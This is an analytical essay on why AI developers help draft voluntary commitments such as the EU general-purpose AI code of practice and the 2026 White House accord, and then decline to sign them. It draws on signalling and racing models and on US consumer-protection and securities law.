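# Why AI Developers Decline to Sign Commitments They Helped Draft

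## What counts as helping to draft a commitment and declining to sign it

On 18 July 2025 Meta, which develops large AI models, announced that it would not sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The code is voluntary and helps companies comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. Kroet's *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* quotes Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, who objected to "legal uncertainties for model developers" and to measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". By then the code's drafters had spent almost nine months hearing from the companies that build general-purpose AI models.

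AI developers often help shape the texts that are supposed to govern them, by commenting on drafts, negotiating clauses or sometimes writing the whole document. Some then decline to sign, although a company that shaped a text would be expected to dislike it less than a company that had no say. This may seem odd partly because people use both terms loosely. "Helped to draft" can mean anything from writing a document to being present while others agreed on it, and "declined to sign" can mean anything from refusing publicly to never being asked.

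### The kinds of text

A company makes a voluntary commitment when it publishes a promise about its conduct without being legally required to. The simplest kind is a pledge, a short text with a list of names, such as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, describes the accord as a single page with four layers of safety controls for AI labs, no penalties and no timeline.

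A code of practice is a detailed voluntary document that shows one way to comply with a law. The EU code has twelve commitments in three chapters, according to MediaLaws' *The GPAI Code of Practice, a long journey not over yet*. The transparency and copyright chapters apply to every provider of a general-purpose model, such as the models behind ChatGPT and Gemini, while the safety and security chapter applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models.

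Providers that don't sign the code must still obey the EU AI Act, but they may comply in other ways, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. Under the European Commission's *General FAQ*, these companies must report their measures to the AI Office, the Commission's unit for these models, and explain how the measures satisfy the Act, for instance by comparing them with those in the code. They may also face more requests for information and for access to their models. For signers, the Commission will focus on whether they follow the code. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, adds that signers can expect smaller fines.

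A developer gives up more by refusing to sign the EU code than by refusing a pledge, where it loses little beyond some goodwill. Refusing a code is therefore better evidence about a company's motives, because its reasons for refusing had to outweigh a real benefit.

Some texts have no signature line. One is the Dumfries House Principles on AI, ten statements of value that grew out of a meeting King Charles III hosted in September 2026. The Ditchley Foundation, a British organisation that convenes discussions on international affairs, published them on 4 December. The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) lists Nvidia, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the companies that helped develop the principles. The Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) credits participants from those companies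 and others as contributors but has no list of signatories.

A company cannot vote on a bill, but it can propose amendments and then write to the legislature to support the bill, oppose it, or support it on condition of further changes. An unconditional public letter of support is the closest equivalent to a signature. If the bill passes, it binds the company whether or not the company supported it.

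### Degrees of drafting role

A developer has a drafting role if it is documented to have written a text, negotiated it, or sent comments that changed it. The White House accord involved most of these roles. Stan relays reports by Semafor and Politico that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, came up with the accord and circulated the draft, which makes him its author. Two of Politico's sources added that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, helped shape the wording along with administration officials, which is a negotiator's role. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch where the executives agreed on the text, and neither company signed.

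On that evidence, the two men were guests and had no role in drafting. If Nadella turned out to have received the draft beforehand and sent back edits, Microsoft would count as a negotiator, and its missing signature would be much more interesting.

Comments are harder to assess. The Standard's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* reports that thirteen independent experts wrote the EU code. The AI Office chose the chairs and vice-chairs partly because they had no financial interest in the outcome. Everyone else, including companies, sent in views. The AI Office's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) records 427 submissions to an opening consultation, 354 on the first draft and 336 on the second. The European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* puts the number of participants at around 1,000, including observers and representatives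 of EU governments. Working group members could fill in a form or questionnaire, or ask to be one of ten preselected speakers at a meeting. With so many people taking part, any one participant's contribution was small.

Model providers had a better way to influence the drafting. The European Commission invited them to separate workshops with the chairs, beginning on 23 October 2024, to inform each round of drafting. MediaLaws reports that the process paused after the third draft drew criticism in March 2025, and that providers were consulted further before the final text came out on 10 July. How close this came to negotiation depends on what changed between March and July and who asked for the changes.

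An invitation to a workshop shows only that a company had access. To show that the company influenced the draft, a researcher would want its submission, the drafts from before and after it, and a change between them in the direction the company had asked for. Even then, if a dozen companies asked for the same change, it is doubtful that any one of them caused it.

Officials' descriptions can't replace that kind of record. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, called the code "co-designed by AI stakeholders", according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice*. She was urging companies to sign at the time, so she had a reason to emphasize how much they had contributed to the code.

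### Degrees of endorsement

Endorsement is a company's formal, public acceptance of a text, by signature or by a statement of support. A signature is the clear case. For the EU code, someone with the authority to bind the company signs a form, and the Commission then publishes the names of signers who agree to be listed. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signers in September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. A signer may withdraw at any time.

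A company can also sign and publish its reservations on the same day. It has still endorsed the text, because it takes on the same commitments as a signer that published no reservations. The reservations are useful because they show which clauses came closest to deterring the company from signing.

Partial signing means accepting some chapters of a document and refusing others. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the safety and security chapter of the EU code's three chapters, so it must show by other means that it meets the legal requirements on transparency and copyright. It makes sense to count this by chapter, as one endorsement and two non-endorsements.

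A company may also welcome a commitment publicly without clearly signing it. In the Ditchley Foundation's announcement, George Osborne, who runs OpenAI's work with national governments, said, "We welcome the Dumfries House Principles for AI". News reports disagree about whether such support amounted to signing. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, follows the BBC in calling OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft signatories. KBY Technologies' *Dumfries House Principles* (2026) relays a report by AI Weekly that no firm formally signed and that royal sources spoke of "voluntary support". KBY Technologies is a small site and its quotation is second-hand, but its version better fits the announcement by the Ditchley Foundation, which published the principles.

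Welcoming a text counts as endorsing it if the company accepts the text as a standard for its own conduct. Osborne's sentence falls just short of that. In the same announcement, the president of the Royal Academy of Engineering also called the principles welcome, and nobody would read that as a commitment by the Academy to follow them. Still, Osborne was speaking for a developer with something to lose, so a reader could reasonably count his words as a weak endorsement.

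A company's absence from a list of signatories does not establish that it refused to sign. Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek have not signed the EU code, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, but they may have decided against it, been indifferent, or neglected to send the form. Meta's case is a refusal in the strict sense because an executive announced it and gave reasons.

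### A test for cases

A case fully counts if the company's influence on the text is documented, the company had an open invitation to endorse it, and it did not do so. A case that lacks one of these can still be informative, but it is weaker in a way that depends on what is missing.

The EU code meets the requirement of an invitation because any provider of a general-purpose model may sign it, as may a company that only plans to become one, and there is no deadline. Meta had the chance to sign and declined. Whether its refusal is a full case depends on how Meta's own comments affected the text, and the fact that there were workshops for providers doesn't show this. The same is true of xAI's decision not to sign two of the chapters.

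Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek had the same open invitation. Without evidence that they influenced the drafting, their absence from the signatories is a weaker case, but it is useful as a baseline. If developers that stayed out of the drafting decline to sign about as often as those that took part, then taking part does not explain why developers decline.

Microsoft and Amazon do not meet the influence requirement in the White House case if they were only guests at the lunch. OpenAI contributed to the text of the Dumfries House Principles and did not sign it, but that counts as declining only if OpenAI was invited to sign, and there is no evidence that anyone asked for signatures.

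### Candidate explanations

Three explanations of why developers decline deserve the most attention. Litigation exposure is the added chance and cost of being sued or penalised because a company made a promise. A developer worried about this will not promise to continue even its good practices. The precedent effect is the risk that a text accepted now becomes the starting point for later law or stricter demands, so a company might refuse even a harmless text. Competitive signalling is when a company signs or refuses in order to show rivals, customers, investors or governments what kind of company it is.

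All of these explanations are fairly clever, and simpler ones should be considered first. The company may have found that the benefits of signing didn't justify doing what the text requires. It may have argued for a different text during the drafting, lost, and still disagreed with the result, or it may never have been asked to sign.

### What the evidence can and cannot show about motives

Companies make these decisions in private, and their public statements rarely point to a single explanation. In Kaplan's statement, for example, the complaint about legal uncertainty fits litigation exposure, while the complaint that the code goes further than the AI Act fits the precedent effect and honest disagreement equally well. He also declared that "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI", which is well beyond what a company needs to say to decline to sign, and looks like a message to governments.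 Bertuzzi reported two weeks later that the US administration was accusing the Commission of forcing American companies to sign, so the message had a sympathetic audience in Washington. None of this shows which reason led Meta to decline, or whether several did.

A company that could not meet a standard at reasonable cost would have little reason to say so publicly, and "legal uncertainty" is a more respectable complaint. Cost therefore probably appears less often in public statements than in the actual decisions. Claims about who drafted what need similar care. The account of Zuckerberg as author of the White House accord relies on unnamed sources, and Meta declined to comment to Politico. The account is probably right, though, because Semafor's and Politico's reports agree and Politico cited five people familiar with the meeting.

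Most refusals before publication never come to light. The talks that produced the Dumfries House Principles were confidential. The King acknowledged robust debate and some disagreement, according to Thesis9's *Are the King's 'Machina Carta' AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026), but who disagreed, and about what, stayed private. A developer that gets a clause removed by threatening to walk away, then supports the rest, will look like a willing supporter, and one that quits early in the talks may leave no public record of having taken part.

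The visible cases are therefore a skewed sample, drawn disproportionately from processes with public drafts and open signature (in practice, the EU code) and from companies that chose to announce their refusal. A company that wants to send a message is more likely to announce its refusal, so counting only announced refusals will make competitive signalling look more common than it is.

Comments on drafts and partial signatures are better evidence of why a company declined to sign than press statements are. If a company raised an objection to an early draft and repeats it when refusing the final text, it did not invent the objection to justify refusing. That is some evidence of real disagreement, although a company's lawyers can also worry about legal exposure from the first draft onwards. Partial signing narrows the possible reasons further, because the company, the regulator and the date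 are the same for the parts it signed and those it refused. xAI signed one chapter of the EU code, so a blanket reluctance to sign anything from Brussels cannot explain why it left out the other two.

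## Theory: why drafting and signing are separate decisions

A company that comments on a draft is trying to change a text that may apply to it whether or not it signs. By the time it decides whether to sign, the text is finished. The two decisions have different risks and benefits, so a company can sensibly take part in the drafting and then refuse to sign.

The EU code can matter even to a developer that doesn't sign it. Meta, which declined to sign, may still end up comparing its measures with the code's to show that it complies with the AI Act, so getting a clause softened during drafting would save it work.

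Pledges can also turn into laws, which would bind companies that never signed. In 2023 fifteen AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) reports that the companies intended to keep these commitments until regulation covering the same issues came into force. The White House accord of September 2026, quoted in Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), similarly states that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

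### A simple model

A company gains from taking part in drafting if

(chance that the text will matter) × (burden its comments remove) > cost of taking part.

It gains from signing if

reputation gain + lighter supervision > added compliance cost + (chance of a claim × loss) + precedent cost.

The company's litigation exposure is the chance of a claim times the loss. The signing condition omits the chance that the text becomes law because the company would bear the law's burden whether or not it signed. Only if its signature makes a law more likely or stricter does that effect count, as part of the precedent cost.

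The figures below are invented, and the unit could be millions of dollars. Taking part in the drafting costs the company 1. The text has a 50% chance of becoming law or a benchmark, and if it does, the company's comments will have cut its burden from 20 to 12. Signing brings 3 in reputation and 2 in lighter supervision, but it adds 2 in compliance costs and a 2% chance of a claim that would cost 200. The precedent cost is zero.

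| Decision | Gain | Cost | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting | 50% × (20 − 12) = 4 | 1 | +3 |
| Signing | 3 + 2 = 5 | 2 + (2% × 200) + 0 = 6 | −1 |

The company does best if it drafts the commitment but does not sign it. Doing both would give it a payoff of 2, which is still better than staying out altogether.

With these figures, drafting pays as long as the text has more than a 12.5% chance of mattering, so the company could be badly wrong about that chance and still be right to take part. Signing pays only if the chance of a claim is below 1.5%, compared with the 2% assumed here. A company's lawyers are very unlikely to be able to tell 1.5% from 2%, so two companies in nearly the same position could decide differently without either making a mistake. The signing decision is this sensitive because the example uses an assumed loss that is rare but very large, which seems a fair description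 of litigation.

The two decisions are also less independent in practice than in the model. Comments that lighten a future law will usually make signing less burdensome too, so companies that helped draft a text should, other things equal, sign it somewhat more often than those that did not. A company that has already decided not to sign has a reason to keep quiet about it, since drafters will do more for a company they still hope will sign.

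James Fearon's *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* models states that first bargain over an agreement and then have to enforce it among themselves. If they expect to deal with each other for a long time, enforcement gets easier, but each state also has more reason to hold out for better terms, because the terms will apply for longer. AI developers might likewise fight hardest over the texts they expect to last. Holding out works less well for them, though, when the text can go ahead without them, as the EU code did without Meta.

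### What a signature tells an audience

How much reputation a company gains by signing depends on who else would sign. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) analyzes the same problem for job applicants. An employer cannot see how productive an applicant will be, so it looks at education. Education is informative only if it is easier for productive people to get than for unproductive ones. Otherwise everyone would get the same amount and the employer would learn nothing from it.

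In Spence's example, one group of workers is worth 1 to the employer and another is worth 2. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least *y* units of education and 1 to everyone else. Each unit costs the first group 1 and the second group 0.5. The less productive workers skip the education if 1 > 2 − *y*, and the more productive ones get it if 2 − *y*/2 > 1. Both conditions hold when *y* is between 1 and 2. If *y* is lower, everyone gets the education, and if it is higher, no one does.

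The same reasoning applies to a pledge, because a careful developer already runs most of the required tests and signing adds little work. If a pledge is so easy that every developer signs it, or so hard that none does, the public learns nothing about the companies from who signed. When the difficulty is between these extremes, only careful developers sign, so the public can infer that those who refuse are careless.

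Spence points out that less productive workers are worse off than they would be if no one could signal, because the employer would then pay everyone according to average productivity. By the same reasoning, a careless developer has a motive to help draft a pledge, because it can try to weaken the requirements until it can sign as easily as any other developer.

This argument holds only if signing costs careful developers less. That is plausible for compliance costs but much less plausible for legal claims. A company's potential losses in court depend on its wealth and number of users as well as its conduct, so a careful company with a billion users may risk more by signing than a reckless start-up with no assets. Spence noted that education may be informative about some jobs and useless for others, because it may be easier for people with one ability but not for people with another. If legal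 claims are the largest cost, signatures distinguish developers by their legal exposure, and anyone who takes a refusal as a sign of carelessness is misreading it.

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender who knows something that a receiver does not, and a receiver whose response affects them both. Sending a message does not itself reduce the sender's payoff. In equilibrium, the sender deliberately reveals only a range within which the truth lies. Under some further assumptions, the receiver can learn more when the two sides' interests are closer.

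When a company comments on a draft, it knows its own compliance costs better than the regulator does and has an incentive to exaggerate them. The regulator knows this and discounts the company's claims. A company that wants roughly what the regulator wants may be able to get a clause changed with a letter, but one that wants something very different will need evidence the regulator can check. The companies that most want a text changed may therefore reduce their burden less than they hoped.

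If developers lose nothing by making or breaking a pledge, careless ones will sign as readily as careful ones, and none will refuse. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) describes the leading AI labs' voluntary commitments in much this way: the labs define the risks, choose the evaluation criteria, judge their own compliance and revise the commitments unilaterally. If a company still refuses a pledge that seems to impose no burden, either the pledge does burden that company in some way outsiders can't see, or the company gains something by refusing.

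Most published pledges expose signers to some losses, but not very large ones. *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk* (Kartik, 2004) studies senders who can talk without penalty but can also send a second kind of message, in which misreporting is penalized. As that penalty shrinks, the model gets arbitrarily close to one with pure cheap talk. For a pledge, part of the penalty is the chance of a legal claim, which is the 4 in expected losses in the worked example. Those expected losses deter the company from signing, but they also help make its signature credible. If they disappeared, the reputation gain of 3 would probably shrink as well, which is a problem for any design that simply shields signers from lawsuits.

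Reputation might make up for some of this. Spence was writing about people who signal rarely, and he noted that more prominent participants in a market can build a reputation for reliability instead. The big AI developers are prominent and often make public promises. But *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which is about states promising not to use powerful AI against others, argues that the damage to a state's reputation from breaking such a promise is probably too small on its own to make the promise credible, because the gains from breaking it could be enormous. This argument applies fairly well to a developer close to a decisive lead, but much less to one deciding whether to publish a safety report on time.

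### Forestalling a law or preparing the way for one

The precedent cost can also be negative, because a voluntary text sometimes prevents a law. Political action is costly for consumers, so they will pay for a campaign only if the law would improve enough on what industry already does. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) argue in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* that an industry can therefore restrain itself just enough to make the campaign not worthwhile. Suppose (again with invented figures) that a law would be worth 10 to the public and would cost 4 to win. Voluntary restraint worth slightly more than 6 is then enough to prevent it. Maxwell and colleagues found some support for this in data on toxic chemicals, where companies reduced their releases when the threat of regulation, measured by membership in conservation groups, was greater.

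The experiments in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* are consistent with this. Fairly modest voluntary environmental programmes made voters, activists and government officials less inclined to seek strict regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part.

On this theory, companies sign while they face the threat of a law and lose interest when the threat fades. They also have less to gain from signing once the law has passed. The AI Act was already law when the EU code came out, so signing the code could not have prevented it, although the EU might still be less inclined to add further rules if companies follow the code well.

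If its rivals' pledge succeeds in preventing a law, a company that refused to sign benefits too. But if it is the only one to refuse, the pledge may fail to prevent the law, which would hurt every company, including the one that refused. The last company to sign is therefore in a strong position to ask for changes to the text.

A voluntary text can also make a law more likely, because it shows that companies can meet its terms and gives legislators wording to copy. Which effect is stronger probably depends on how detailed the text is. A vague pledge reassures people but gives legislators little to copy, whereas a long code with defined procedures is already close to a regulation. If so, a company worried about precedent should be more reluctant to sign a detailed code than a one-page accord, even if it already does everything in the code.

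### Free riding

The signing condition leaves out the commitment's benefits. If restraint by AI developers makes a disaster less likely, non-signers are safer too. A self-interested company will count only the part of this benefit that depends on its own signature, which is small and which the model treats as zero.

Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, modeled agreements among countries that share a natural resource and have no outside authority to enforce a deal. In both of his models, when many countries shared the resource, agreements could improve little on the outcome countries would reach without cooperating.

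Barrett points out in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* that a treaty can leave a problem unsolved even when every country with a stake joins and complies, because each may still contribute too little. This happens when countries would leave a more demanding treaty and nobody could credibly punish them for leaving. He adds that cooperation is often hardest to achieve where it would do the most good, because deterring free riders in those cases takes heavy penalties that also hurt the countries imposing them.

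For AI commitments, this predicts that companies will refuse to sign demanding texts and that many will sign weak ones. So it would be a mistake to judge a pledge by how many companies signed it.

Only a handful of companies develop the most advanced models, but even that may be too many for full cooperation. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, finds that only a small number of countries can sustain full cooperation, but what counts as small depends on the problem, ranging from fewer than three to at least 200.

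Unlike countries, companies have governments above them. Barrett attributes the high participation in the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, to its threat of trade restrictions against countries that stayed out. A government can put similar pressure on companies much more easily, and the EU does so mildly by supervising signers more lightly.

A company that intends to free ride by not signing, and is sure the text will stay voluntary, should want the text to be strict, because strict terms would slow down the rivals that sign. A company that asks for weaker terms presumably expects them to apply to it eventually, or has not ruled out signing.

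### Models of AI racing

Recent economic models apply this reasoning to AI developers. In Gan's model, each lab divides its computing power among making its AI systems more capable, doing safety research and serving customers. A lab that moves faster has a better chance of winning a commercial prize but also raises the risk of a catastrophe that would ruin every lab.

Gan asks how much a one-month delay would have to reduce risk before a lab accepted it. He measures this in cumulative hazard, which adds up the risk in each month. With three labs, a rule binding all of them and serving their joint interest would require the delay if it reduced the hazard by at least 0.0025. A lab deciding alone would want a reduction of about 0.083, roughly 33 times as much. Most of the difference, 0.075, comes from the fear of losing the prize to a rival. Another 0.005 arises because each lab counts only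 a third of the hazard it creates.

Gan then supposes that one lab slows to the pace such a rule would set. Its two rivals cut the share of computing power they spend on capability research from 50% to 35%, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. The probability would have fallen to 6% if the rule had bound all three labs. The first lab gets about 27% of the safety benefit and gives up much of its chance at the prize. Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge on speed would not hold. The White House accord does not mention speed, so labs could sign it without giving up anything in the race, much like the countries that join Barrett's weak treaties.

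These numbers illustrate a mechanism and are not estimates. The 75% comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. When Gan starts from 25% instead, a lab deciding alone wants about 7 times the reduction that the common rule would accept, so the gap remains but is far smaller.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, are more hopeful about restraint without government. Their model has two firms and a safety threshold that rises at a steady rate. Disaster is possible only while the leading firm's capability exceeds that threshold. When the hazard is low, both firms race. When it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium but pacing is, and the leader pauses to let safety catch up because it has too much to lose. At intermediate levels, either racing or pacing can last, depending on what each firm expects of the other.

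A signature seems most likely to matter in this middle range, where a pledge might persuade each firm that the other will hold back. Firms would break a pledge to slow down if the hazard were low, and would not need one if it were high. Fudenberg and Koh also find that pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide their latest capabilities for a while, since a firm that cheats can build a lead before its rival responds. A promise to go slowly is therefore worth more if the company also discloses what it has built internally.

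A company can sincerely want a rule and still refuse to be the only one bound by it. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI about as capable as people across most tasks. Above a certain market size, the firms race even though each expects to lose from achieving AGI. Ways of committing in advance help in some environments but not all.

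*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that participants responded to their opponent's previous move, and that those who were behind were more inclined to choose unsafe development. If companies behave the same way, those that are behind should be the most likely to refuse commitments that would slow them down. A laboratory game is weak evidence about firms with boards and lawyers, but the prediction is easy to check against the list of companies that refused.

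### When refusing is the message

A missing signature can mean opposite things. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models pairs of developers that race for a prize and can first agree to act safely. A developer that agrees and then cuts corners risks a punishment that slows it down, but one that never agreed goes unpunished, and the paper calls its risk-taking "honest".

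Which developers refuse to commit depends on how likely disaster is. When it is unlikely, developers that refuse the agreement and take risks do best. At intermediate levels of risk, those that commit and punish cheats do best. When disaster is very likely, those that act safely without committing do best, presumably because the commitment is a burden and they would have acted safely anyway. A company that does not sign could therefore be the most reckless in the industry or among the most careful, and outsiders can tell which only from its conduct.

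A company may also refuse because it wants a particular audience to see it refuse. The reputation term in the model is a sum over audiences. Signing might add 3 to a company's reputation with its customers but subtract 5 from its reputation with a government that dislikes the text, for a total of −2.

By Spence's condition, a refusal is also believable only if it would hurt an insincere company more than a sincere one. Any company can refuse a pledge in order to please a politician, but refusing the EU code meets the condition. A company that finds the code unworkable loses little by giving up lighter supervision, because it was not going to meet the terms anyway, while one that could easily comply loses a real benefit.

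A company worried only about lawsuits or costs gains nothing from announcing its refusal, so Meta's announcement counts slightly in favour of signalling. But journalists were bound to ask Meta about the code, and it may just have wanted to give its own account first.

### The sizes of the terms

Theory does not determine the size of any of these terms, and a refusal shows only that a company thought the total was negative. In the worked example, the company has a net loss of 1 and refuses to sign whether expected claims are 4 and the precedent cost is zero or the other way around, but its reason for refusing is different in each case.

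The AI models do not avoid this problem. Gan assumed that the labs spend half their computing power on capability research and calculated how strong competition would have to be to explain that, rather than measuring its strength. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review that covers such models, lists as open questions how public scandals change developers' incentives and which institutions would best align those incentives with safety.

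Comparisons between cases are more promising, because each explanation predicts a different pattern of refusals. If companies refuse mainly because of claims, they should refuse more often where courts and regulators hold them to their promises. If they are worried about precedent, they should object even to clauses they already follow, especially while a legislature is considering a bill on the same subject. If the obstacle is compliance cost, a company offered several chapters should sign the ones that match its existing practice and decline the rest.

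## Legal evidence: what a signature adds to a developer's exposure

A company that publishes safety policies can be sued over them whether or not it signs anything else. Litigation exposure therefore explains a refusal to sign only if the signature adds to that exposure, such as by supporting a claim that would fail if the company had only its policies. In the worked example, the company faced a 2% chance of a claim costing 200. If its policies already accounted for 1.5 percentage points of that chance, signing would add 0.5% × 200 = 1 in expected losses instead of 4. The net result would rise from −1 to +2, and the company would sign.

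US law has no general rule that makes a voluntary pledge enforceable. Plaintiffs and regulators have to fit a broken promise into an older kind of claim, such as deception, securities fraud or negligence. Antitrust law works the other way round, because a company can get into trouble by keeping the promise. (Signing the EU code also has effects under European law, which are a separate matter.)

### Deceptive practices

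Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. Only the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, can sue under it. To prove deception, the FTC must show that a claim or omission was likely to mislead reasonable consumers and mattered to their choices. It does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone or that anyone lost money.

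A signature can add to a developer's legal exposure, as a case against Google shows. Google belonged to the Network Advertising Initiative, an industry group whose code required members to disclose how they collected data. In 2012 the FTC alleged that Google had tracked users of Apple's Safari browser after telling them it would not, and that its claim to follow the group's code was a further misrepresentation. Google paid $22.5 million to settle. However, the FTC could seek a penalty only because Google was already under an order from an earlier privacy case. For a first offence, the agency usually gets an order governing future conduct, often for 20 years, and the Supreme Court's decision in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) made it harder for the agency to recover money for consumers. A developer that broke a pledge for the first time would therefore probably face years of supervision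 before it faced a large fine.

States have their own consumer laws, and the best-known case about voluntary promises arose under California's. In the 1990s critics accused Nike of buying shoes from factories with abusive working conditions. Nike responded in press releases and in letters to newspapers and university presidents. Marc Kasky, a California activist, sued, claiming that some of these statements were false. Nike argued that the First Amendment protected them as part of a public debate. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002) the California Supreme Court held, by four votes to three, that the statements were commercial speech, because a company had made them about its own operations to an audience that included its customers. States may punish misleading commercial speech. Nike settled in 2003 for $1.5 million, before any court had decided whether its statements were false.

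The case shows the risk of making factual claims more than the risk of signing pledges. Kasky could have brought the same suit even if Nike had never signed anything. He also sued on behalf of the public without having lost anything himself. Since 2004, California has required private plaintiffs to have lost money or property because of the practice, and in a case about false statements that generally means having relied on them. Very few chatbot subscribers have read the pledges the developer signed. State attorneys general do not have to meet this requirement, so they are the more serious threat.

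Vague pledges rarely support a legal claim, because a reasonable consumer would not take "we are committed to safety" as a fact about a product. But in 2024 the District of Columbia's highest court revived a suit by Earth Island Institute, an environmental group, over Coca-Cola's statements about sustainability, and held that even aspirational statements can mislead consumers. The court decided only that the case could continue, and the District's law is unusually generous to non-profit plaintiffs.

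The recent consumer cases against AI developers are about what companies told users. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026 for allegedly misleading users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot. Law360's *Anthropic Can't Ditch Ad Fight Over Claude Usage Rates* describes a proposed class action over how much usage Anthropic advertised with its most expensive Claude subscriptions. A federal magistrate judge trimmed the case but let it continue, finding the advertising "plausibly misleading". Customers have paid for usage and can measure it, which most people could not say of a safety pledge.

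A signature often adds few new promises. On its web page about how it is "meeting and working towards" its voluntary commitments, Anthropic reports considerable overlap in what the various frameworks require. A company that has already promised outside testing in three places hardly changes its position by promising it in a fourth. The page may expose Anthropic more than the signatures do, because it describes what the company is actually doing.

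A company can revise its own policies to keep them accurate when its practices change, but it cannot edit a shared text it has signed without the other parties' agreement. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which describes itself as a "voluntary framework" for managing catastrophic risks, first appeared in September 2023 and had reached version 3.0 by February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) followed in July. If a company's practices no longer match a shared text it has signed, it must withdraw publicly, persuade the other parties to amend the text, or leave a promise standing that it no longer keeps. The exposure from a signature is therefore likely to grow with time, and a lawyer who thinks a pledge is harmless today could still reasonably advise against signing it.

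State legislation has narrowed even this difference. SB 53, a 2025 California law, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and prohibits materially false statements about whether they follow it. A developer covered by such a law may face more legal risk for breaking its own policy than for breaking a pledge.

### The FTC's 2026 investigation

An FTC spokesperson confirmed that the agency has subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). The agency had opened the investigation that summer. It became public at the end of September, amid scrutiny of security incidents that the companies had not previously disclosed (Walker, 2026, *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*).

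The FTC sent the subpoenas on 14 October. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reports that the agency also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives on 26 October. A person familiar with the subpoenas told Curi that each ran to more than 50 pages and asked for documents about security incidents and safeguards, along with marketing materials and privacy policies. Individuals at other AI companies received similar demands, but the FTC did not name them. Anthropic told investors that the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its models.

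It is unclear how far the investigation rests on public promises. Investigators building a deception case would want marketing materials and privacy policies, to compare what the companies told users with what happened in the incidents. But the FTC can also charge a company with unfairness, even if the company made no promise. It must then show that a practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, that consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and that the benefits do not outweigh it. Nothing reported so far connects the demands to a signed commitment, and the White House accord cannot have prompted the investigation, because companies signed it only on 29 September.

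Anthropic's prospectus, the document it published for investors before selling shares, suggests a political cause. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes its warning that the company's views on AI safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". Anthropic has an interest in presenting itself as a target, and the FTC is also investigating OpenAI. But if Anthropic is even partly right, a company that argues loudly for safety can attract regulators whether or not it signs anything.

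### Claims by investors

Investors usually sue under Rule 10b-5, the main US rule against securities fraud. They must prove that the company made a materially false or misleading statement, that it did so knowingly or recklessly, that they relied on the statement when buying or selling shares, and that it caused their loss. Companies often argue in defence that the statement was only aspirational and that no reasonable investor would have relied on it.

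*Singh v. Cigna* (2019) is the leading case for that defence. Cigna, a health insurer, had told investors that it had policies and procedures for complying with the rules of Medicare, the federal health programme for older people. It had also affirmed the importance of integrity in its code of ethics. Medicare's regulator then found serious failures and barred some of Cigna's plans from enrolling new patients, and the share price fell. The federal appeals court in New York upheld the dismissal of the investors' suit because it considered the statements too generic for investors to take as an assurance that Cigna was complying.

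Five years earlier, the same court reached the opposite result in *Meyer v. JinkoSolar*. JinkoSolar, a Chinese solar panel maker, had described its pollution control equipment and said that teams monitored its waste around the clock, but it had not mentioned that the equipment was failing to prevent serious pollution. The court held that such a detailed description could lead investors to believe that the system worked. A developer that only tells investors it "takes security seriously" is in Cigna's position, but describing a monitoring team that works day and night would bring it closer to JinkoSolar's.

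The company's signature on the statement hardly matters in these cases. Cigna's code of ethics would be no more specific if other insurers had signed it. A signed pledge matters to investors mainly if the company cites it to them, or if the text is much more precise than anything the company publishes itself.

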